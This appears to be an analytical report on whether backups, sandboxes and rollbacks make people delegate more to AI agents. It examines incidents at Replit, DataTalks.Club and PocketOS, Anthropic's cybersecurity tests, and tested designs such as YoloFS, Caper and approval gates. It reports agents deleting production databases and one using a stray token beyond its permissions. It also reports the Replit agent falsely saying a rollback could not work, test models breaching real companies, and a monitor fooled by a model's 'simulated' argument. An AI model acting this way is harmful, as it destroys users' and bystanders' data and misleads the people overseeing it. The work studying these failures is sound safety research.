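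Some users removed a safeguard to get work done. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Sandboxes that were too tight or too loose contributed to 41 reports.

### Replit: a rollback that worked

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent. After nine days, the agent deleted the production database. According to SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

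Lemkin relied on two protections that he didn't really have. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, to change nothing, but Replit had no way to enforce the instruction. He had also assumed that the preview version of his app used its own database, but development and production shared one.

Lemkin had a working rollback, but the agent told him a rollback couldn't restore the database, and at first he believed it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation at the time listed database changes among the things a rollback would reverse. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin reported that "the rollback did work". He later told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent's claim if he had known at the time what he had since learned.

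It isn't clear what Lemkin thought about rollback before the deletion. But afterwards he quite readily believed it was impossible, which suggests he hadn't been counting on it. If so, the incident is a poor example of risk compensation, even though a checkpoint reversed the damage.

The shared database probably helped with the recovery as well as causing the accident, because rollback covered the development environment and the production data was stored there. Replit has since separated the development and production databases, so checkpoints no longer cover production data. Restoring that data now takes a separate procedure, which reaches back 7 or 28 days depending on the customer's plan, according to Replit's *Data recovery*. An agent is now much less likely to damage production data, but a user who remembers the 2025 story could easily expect a checkpoint to restore it.

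The Stack doubted that the app should be called a production system and noted that Lemkin hadn't published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

### DataTalks.Club: backups that disappeared with the database

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. In February 2026, he asked Claude Code to set up a second website on Amazon's cloud service, where the course platform already ran. The agent advised him to keep the two separate, but he wanted to save $5 to $10 a month by sharing some infrastructure. He told the story in his newsletter, alexeyondata, under the title *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

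Grigorev managed his cloud services with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes them and keeps a list of the ones it controls. He had just changed laptops, and the list was still on the old one, so Terraform behaved as if none of the services existed and began creating duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

While the agent was doing this, Grigorev copied an archive over from the old laptop. He didn't notice that the agent had unpacked it and replaced the new list with the old one, which included the production system. The agent then proposed having Terraform delete everything on its list, since this would be simpler than removing the duplicates one at a time. Grigorev let it go ahead, and Terraform deleted the production database, which held two and a half years of students' work.

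Grigorev's interview in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* is the best evidence in any of these cases that someone relied on a safeguard. He said he didn't panic at first because he knew that Amazon made a backup every night. He hadn't known that deleting the database would delete those backups too. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

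Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied" both on the agent and on backups that he assumed existed. The details only partly support reading this as risk compensation. He was running the agent with approval prompts turned off, but he didn't give the backups as his reason. He let the last command run because he thought it would delete only duplicates. His trust in the backups therefore better explains his calm afterwards than what he had let the agent do.

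After the accident, he added stronger protection, including backups that would survive the loss of the database and a nightly test of whether they could be restored. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands and began to review every plan himself. He gave agents less autonomy as he added protection, the opposite of what risk compensation predicts, although nearly losing the data was an obvious reason to be more careful.

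In the interview, however, Grigorev explained why he still kept development and production in one Amazon account. Separating them would be ideal, he said, but he didn't want to pay too much and "for now I've got backups I trust". He knowingly accepted a risk because he had protection against its consequences. If the new backups are as independent as he believes, this is a reasonable choice for someone who works alone.

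### PocketOS: from staging to production in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database. The founder, Crane, wrote his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, while he was still trying to recover the data.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it had a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds.

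Crane had several protections, and all of them failed. The staging environment didn't stop the agent from finding a token that also worked on production. The project's rules prohibited destructive commands, but they were only text in the agent's instructions. Crane thought the token could only manage web addresses, but it gave full access. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared with the data. Railway's documentation mentioned this, but Crane says it was buried.

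Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Deletions through its API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately. The undo therefore protected people using the website but not agents, which mostly use the API. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the API and delayed the deletion of backups.

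Eleven days earlier, a customer deleted the wrong volume through the API and asked for help in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made through the website. The customer didn't mention an agent, so a person may have made this mistake without one.

Much of the harm at PocketOS fell on people who had no say in how the company used agents. On the Saturday morning after the deletion, drivers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware also reported, but by then the rental companies had worked through the weekend without it.

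Crane's misunderstanding of the token affected his behavior. He writes that PocketOS would never have stored it if he had known it could delete production data. In this he resembles the mistaken user in the elasticity model. But he was writing in hindsight, during a dispute in which he had already contacted lawyers. His statement is also about where he kept a token, and doesn't show that he supervised the agent less closely because he had backups or a staging environment.

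Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular tasks or environments. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens were available, but that Railway's setup process didn't make it obvious which one to choose.

### When a live system is mistaken for a copy

Sometimes the agent, rather than the person supervising it, misjudges the protection. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report based on a developer's Reddit post, describes an agent that mistook a live database for a disposable one.

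The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's production database and let it run commands and fix problems without asking. The agent used a tool that works out database changes by wiping and rebuilding a temporary copy, but it gave the tool the production database instead of the copy. The tool reset all 22 tables, including the site's users and reviews. The developer recovered most of the data from backups and other sources but still had to rebuild the site.

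The tool's procedure is normally a safeguard because it tests changes on something that doesn't matter. It became destructive when the agent pointed it at the wrong database. The report doesn't mention whether the developer would have been more cautious without backups.

### Security tests without the expected boundary

A similar mistake in Anthropic's own testing affected outside organisations. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. The earliest incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

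The testers ran the models without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with the released versions, relying on isolation that wasn't in place. Omitting those safeguards is standard practice in such tests, and reasonable as long as the models can't reach anything real. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. In one, the model downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

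The testers usually turn the safeguards off to measure what a model can do, not because a sandbox has made them feel safe, so this isn't a clear case of risk compensation. A model can also cause similar problems when nobody is mistaken about the boundary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate UK AI Security Institute test in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access.

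The incidents also provide some evidence on whether a model becomes less careful when it seems to be in a sandbox. Anthropic first disclosed three of them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and attributed them largely to the models' belief that their targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

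Anthropic tested this by rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a false sense of safety had been the main cause, the model's behaviour should have changed more as the evidence against it grew.

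The other models behaved differently. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that its target was real, which fits risk compensation better, but it carried on in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but wrongly assumed the company was part of the exercise, a mistake about permission rather than about whether a sandbox would contain the damage. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

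Anthropic also recreated the Mythos 5 scenario as a genuine simulation. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. This behavior could reflect risk compensation or a correct inference that nobody could be hurt, and the result can't distinguish between the two.

A mistaken belief about the boundary can also weaken other safeguards. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. One that checks a model's reasoning for sabotage or recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated.

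### What these cases can and can't show

A single case can prove that a gap exists. Before PocketOS lost its database, a Railway customer who read about the 48-hour window could reasonably have assumed that it applied to every deletion. Cases also show how small gaps can combine. Grigorev could have avoided the loss by keeping the two websites separate, moving the list before he began or refusing the last command.

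Backups can also fail together with the data they protect, as happened at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. The same may have happened in Sweden in October 2026, when an agent reportedly deleted a finished season of a television competition. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the backup system had failed and the producers had to edit the season again from the raw footage. This account relies on a newspaper's unnamed sources, and the broadcaster blamed "the human factor" instead of AI.

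Several people recovered their data from copies they hadn't planned to use. Amazon restored Grigorev's data from a copy he couldn't see. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026) describes a man who lost 15 years of family photos after asking Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. He got them back only because Apple's cloud storage keeps deleted files for 30 days. Recoveries like these make agents look safer than they would if users had only their own precautions.

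It is much harder to show that a safeguard led someone to grant more autonomy. For the better-documented cases, the table lists what people believed about the safeguard and the evidence that this belief changed what they allowed the agent to do.

| Case | Mistaken belief | Evidence that it changed what people allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | The preview had its own database | Lemkin developed the app as though live data were separate, but never said he would have stopped otherwise |
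| DataTalks.Club | The nightly backups would survive | He stayed calm after the loss, but didn't link the backups to turning off prompts |
| PocketOS | The token could only manage web addresses | Crane says he wouldn't have stored it otherwise |
| Anthropic's tests | The models had no internet access | Testers ran them without cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard |

Finding that most victims had backups wouldn't show whether backups make people careless either. Suppose 90% of agent users have backups. If backups don't affect behaviour, about 90% of the people who have accidents will have backups too. If backups make people so careless that they have twice as many accidents, the share rises only to 95%. To tell these two possibilities apart reliably, researchers would need about 270 comparable cases and the true share of users with backups. Public reports clearly favour dramatic losses,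 so researchers would also need a sample without that bias.

People who describe an accident often have an interest in how others see it. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, Railway was defending its product, and Docker sells sandboxes. Docker's list includes a 13-hour outage at Amazon that newspaper sources attributed to Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

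An agent's own explanation isn't reliable evidence of what caused an incident. When Crane asked the agent to explain why it had deleted PocketOS's database, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That guess may have had little to do with why it acted. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

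Investigators could learn more from a user's settings history. If she turned off approval prompts months before she set up backups, the backups can't have been her reason. If she turned the prompts off the day after her first successful rollback, risk compensation is a much more plausible explanation, particularly if other users did the same.

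## Tested designs for limiting harm outside the protection

PocketOS lost its database partly because its hosting company's undo covered deletions through the website but not through the API. Designers can respond to gaps like this in four ways. They can hold an agent's changes until a person commits them, ask for approval only before irreversible actions, show the user what the protection misses, or give an agent less autonomy after each rollback. Researchers have tested the first two and part of the third, but the fourth is only a proposal so far.

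### Holding changes until a person commits them

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between the agent and the disk. When a command changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the original alone, while the agent carries on as if the original had changed. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes, and only the user can commit or discard them.

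Staging doesn't protect secrets such as passwords, because reading a file can't be undone. YoloFS therefore pauses a command that tries to open a file outside the permitted folders and asks the user whether to allow access to that file. If a programmer's build command pulled in a malicious package that tried to read her login key, she would be asked about the key rather than the build command. If she doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses access.

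Zhong and colleagues tested the design on 11 small projects in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. In one, for example, a code checker deleted source files. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight projects and accepted the changes in the other three. In one of those three, it saw that a deployment script had deleted the source folder but took this for normal deployment. A user could still have rejected the accepted changes, because they were waiting for review. But no users took part in the test, and an agent that calls a deletion normal could easily persuade a tired reviewer.

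On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and succeeded about equally often (99% and 98%). Codex also needed 0.4 because of its sandbox. A script gave all the responses and always chose "allow". The count excludes the final review, so YoloFS moves some of the user's work to the end of the session instead of removing it.

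Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, repeated the hidden-damage test on 102 tasks with a different model. Damage remained in 35.3% of tasks with YoloFS's interface and 71.6% with no approval. With YoloFS, damage remained in only 3 of the 66 runs in which the agent undid something, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it undid nothing. The researchers turned permissions off and judged the files before any human review, so they tested the agent's ability to correct itself and not the whole design. The two conditions also used different harnesses.

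On a second set of tasks, which included leaks and network attacks, harm was slightly more common with YoloFS (21.2%) than without approval (19.7%), a difference that could be chance. Wu, Chen and colleagues attribute this to credentials, which can't be recalled once an agent has sent them. Their breakdown only partly supports this explanation. Harm from outbound connections doubled, but information leaks fell slightly, and file destruction rose from 14.9% to 27.7%. A human reviewer could still have rejected the destructive file changes.

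The paper's own system, Caper, takes the decision away from the agent. It runs each command in a container without network access, gives a second model a report of what the command did, and keeps the result only if that model approves. Harm fell to 7.8% on the hidden-damage tasks and 6.7% on the second set. Caper blocked 1.0% of harmless commands that looked identical to the dangerous ones, compared with 61.8% when the second model saw the conversation but no report of effects. This supports the GoEX argument that results are easier to judge than proposed actions, at least when the judge is a model. But Caper can't test an email or a payment this way, because it works only if nothing leaves the container.

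*Cordon* (2026) extends staging beyond files by holding a task's local changes and pending effects together until a single commit. The longer an action waits, though, the more likely it is that circumstances have changed. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data snapshot that is valid when the agent reads it but becomes invalid before the agent uses it. Software could catch this by checking the snapshot's validity again before committing. Refusing to commit whenever the snapshot's record has changed would also block the work after a harmless change, such as an added audit note. *Guarded Commits* (2026) proposes tying a person's approval to the exact state and evidence she reviewed.

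### Asking only before actions that nobody can reverse

Waghmare and Sufi based an approval gate on their five classes of reversibility. The gate requires approval before actions that are compensable, hard to recover or irreversible, and leaves the rest to the agent's existing permission rules. It treats unrecognised tools as irreversible. It also treats any action that could send data out after the agent has read something as irreversible, unless the user has approved the destination in advance.

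Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on simulated office, banking, travel and customer-service tasks, and counted where the gate would have triggered a prompt. The agent encountered planted malicious instructions in 949 runs. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and they could identify the action responsible in 29 of those 47. The table compares their gate with simpler rules.

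| Rule | Harmful actions caught (of 29) | Approval prompts in 1,209 benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Waghmare and Sufi's gate | 29 | 1,904 |
| The gate, with web reading classed as harmless | 18 | 1,891 |
| An earlier version that asked before every web visit | 29 | 1,911 |

All 11 of the gate's extra catches depend on how it classifies web reading. Even opening a web page can leak a secret, because the agent can include the secret in the address it requests. But asking before every web visit caught the same 29 actions with only seven more prompts on benign runs, so tracking what the agent had read added very little in this test.

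The gate didn't reduce the number of prompts either. Simulated airline, retail and telecoms work produced 1,819 of its 1,904 prompts, as many as under the rule of asking before any change. Few changes to a customer's booking or order are exactly reversible, so the gate could let little through without asking. It might avoid more prompts for an agent that mostly edits files, but the replay contained no coding tasks.

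In one version, the gate skipped the prompt for some file edits if the software had first saved a copy of the file. This design deliberately uses risk compensation, giving the agent more autonomy because a checkpoint exists. Fifteen edits qualified, and all 15 copies restored the original exactly. The change removed one prompt from the benign runs and 14 from the runs with planted instructions, and the gate still caught all 29 harmful actions.

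*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of how agents ruin correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake, also tested a gate on irreversible actions. The gate blocked deletions and other destructive steps until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time. It cut this over-correction by about 72%, though the agents often still accepted the false accusation.

Reversibility is also a matter of degree. *POLAR* (2026) scores an action by whether a later one could undo it or make up for it. An exact inverse gets its full weight *w*, a compensating action gets

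w × (1 − loss)

and an irreversible action gets zero. With *w* = 1, a refund that loses a tenth of the payment's value in fees would score 0.9. A company could then require approval below a chosen score.

A more serious objection is that reversible actions can do a lot of harm before anyone reverses them. If the agent breaks the order form on Friday evening, restoring it on Monday doesn't recover the sales lost over the weekend. Waghmare and Sufi accept this and recommend using their classes alongside limits on severity. Users might also come to assume that any action without a prompt is safe. The replay can't test this, since nobody was there to answer the prompts.

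### Showing what the protection misses

A prompt helps only if the user can tell what is at stake. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests make clear whether the user can reverse the action. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may have been tired. Pochampally and colleagues suggest making an agent's side effects visible, but neither study tested its ideas.

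In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested a related display on 80 volunteers. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a report, then asks to send the report. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so an ordinary approval prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

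Each volunteer used one of four displays to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log lowered it to 32.5%. The fourth display contained the same facts as the log but also stated the consequence, for instance that the attachment was built from raw invoices. People who saw it approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests.

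Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. After statistical adjustment, the consequence statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

Decisions also took longer with the better display, at a median of 33.2 seconds compared with 16.3 for the conventional prompt. At those rates, 100 prompts would take about 55 minutes instead of 27. Wu and colleagues, who surveyed developers, advise managers to count supervision as work and leave enough time for it.

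People who saw the consequence statement also approved fewer legitimate requests, 85.8% compared with 91.7%. This matters more when unsafe requests are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were unsafe and people approved at the same rates as in the study, showing the statement would stop about three more unsafe requests and about 58 more legitimate ones. In practice, people who rarely see an unsafe request would probably reject fewer of both kinds.

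A clear summary can also make people stop checking the facts behind it. Hossain and colleagues try to prevent this by linking each statement in the summary to the recorded events and marking where evidence is missing. They haven't yet tested whether people notice when a summary is wrong. In a separate test without people, their software blocked every action that it classified as a violation or couldn't classify. One agent completed 83% of its legitimate tasks when the records were complete and 77% when they had gaps.

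A display could also show the user whether the sandbox still works. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and found that many showed that the agent was in a sandbox, but few showed the sandbox's "health", which could include its age and any sign that activity had leaked out. They recommend that regulators prioritize this display because developers have little commercial reason to add it. A check for internet access might have exposed months earlier that the isolation in Anthropic's security tests was faulty.

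The proposal is untested and could backfire. Suppose a sandbox is broken in 2 of every 100 sessions and the display detects one of the two. If a reassuring green light leads the user to run 200 sessions instead of 100, she will unknowingly use a broken sandbox twice, the same number of times as in 100 sessions without the display. Feng and colleagues warn that poor measures could deceive users and want researchers to check for such effects. A safer version would show nothing when it finds no fault, and would stop the agent when it finds one or can't run its checks.

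### Making rollbacks count against future autonomy

Bhatia and Neuman propose a lasting penalty to counter the moral hazard of easy recovery. Each agent would have a reputation score that affected how far other systems trusted it. Every recovery the agent triggered would lower the score, even if the recovery worked perfectly. They compare this to aviation safety programmes, which record near misses.

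Chan and colleagues instead propose that users pay for access to rollback through an insurance premium, a deductible or a share of each recovery's cost. They also ask whether access should depend on how reliable the agent is. Neither proposal has been tested.

Shavell's accident example gives an idea of how large a deductible would have to be. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the chance of an accident from 15% to 10%. If someone else pays for the rollback, a user with a deductible of D takes moderate care only if

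0.05 × D > 3

so D must be above 60. When undo reduces the loss from an accident to 19, a deductible that high would make her too careful, unless each accident also does more than 41 of harm that undo can't repair. The right deductible therefore depends on out-of-scope harm, which is the part that companies know least about.

A deductible also discourages people from using rollback when they should. If leaving a mistake in place costs the user 40 and the deductible is 60, she will leave it there, even though fixing it would cost only 19. The operator could waive the charge for mistakes that users report promptly, but this would weaken the incentive to avoid them.

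Penalising the agent for rollbacks creates a similar problem. In the repeat of the YoloFS test, runs in which the agent undid something rarely ended in harm, while runs in which it undid nothing almost always did. If every rollback lowered an agent's score, agents that noticed their mistakes would look worse than those that didn't. Penalties would also discourage the experimentation that undo is meant to allow. The fairest remedy is to penalise only recoveries from changes that had already reached the real system, not rollbacks inside a staging environment.

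The aviation comparison is weaker than it first appears, because a near miss can be recorded without punishing anyone for it. Chan and colleagues suggest that confidential incident reporting, as in aviation, could make companies less afraid to admit failures. A company could likewise record every rollback for its engineers but restrict an agent only after a pattern of serious failures.

A permanent tally would also penalise the agents that do the most work. An agent that needs 10 recoveries in 1,000 tasks is probably more reliable than one that needs 2 in 20, but it would have five times as many marks. A rate would be fairer, and older failures could count for less. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) gives one reason to let penalties fade. In its experiments, agents checked a teammate's work more after a failure, and trust returned slowly. Agents that kept verifying everything hesitated longer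 and were more likely to fail through indecision than misplaced trust.

### Whether people stay careful

None of these tests measured whether people became more or less careful over time. A script answered YoloFS's permission requests, a model made Caper's decisions, and Waghmare and Sufi replayed runs that had already ended. Hossain and colleagues studied people, but each participant took part in a single session of about 20 minutes.

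The table shows how much extra delegation would cancel each gain in the results, assuming that the extra tasks are as risky as the original ones and that nobody catches the remaining mistakes later.

| Design | Measure of harm | Without the design | With the design | Increase in tasks or requests that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YoloFS's agent interface | Tasks with hidden damage | 71.6% | 35.3% | 2.0 times |
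| Caper | Tasks with hidden damage | 71.6% | 7.8% | 9.2 times |
| Caper | Tasks with leaks and other harms | 19.7% | 6.7% | 2.9 times |
| Consequence statement | Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 24.2% | 2.3 times |

People may also become less careful with the same design after a few months. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when unsafe requests are rare, and recommend that future studies vary how often these requests appear.
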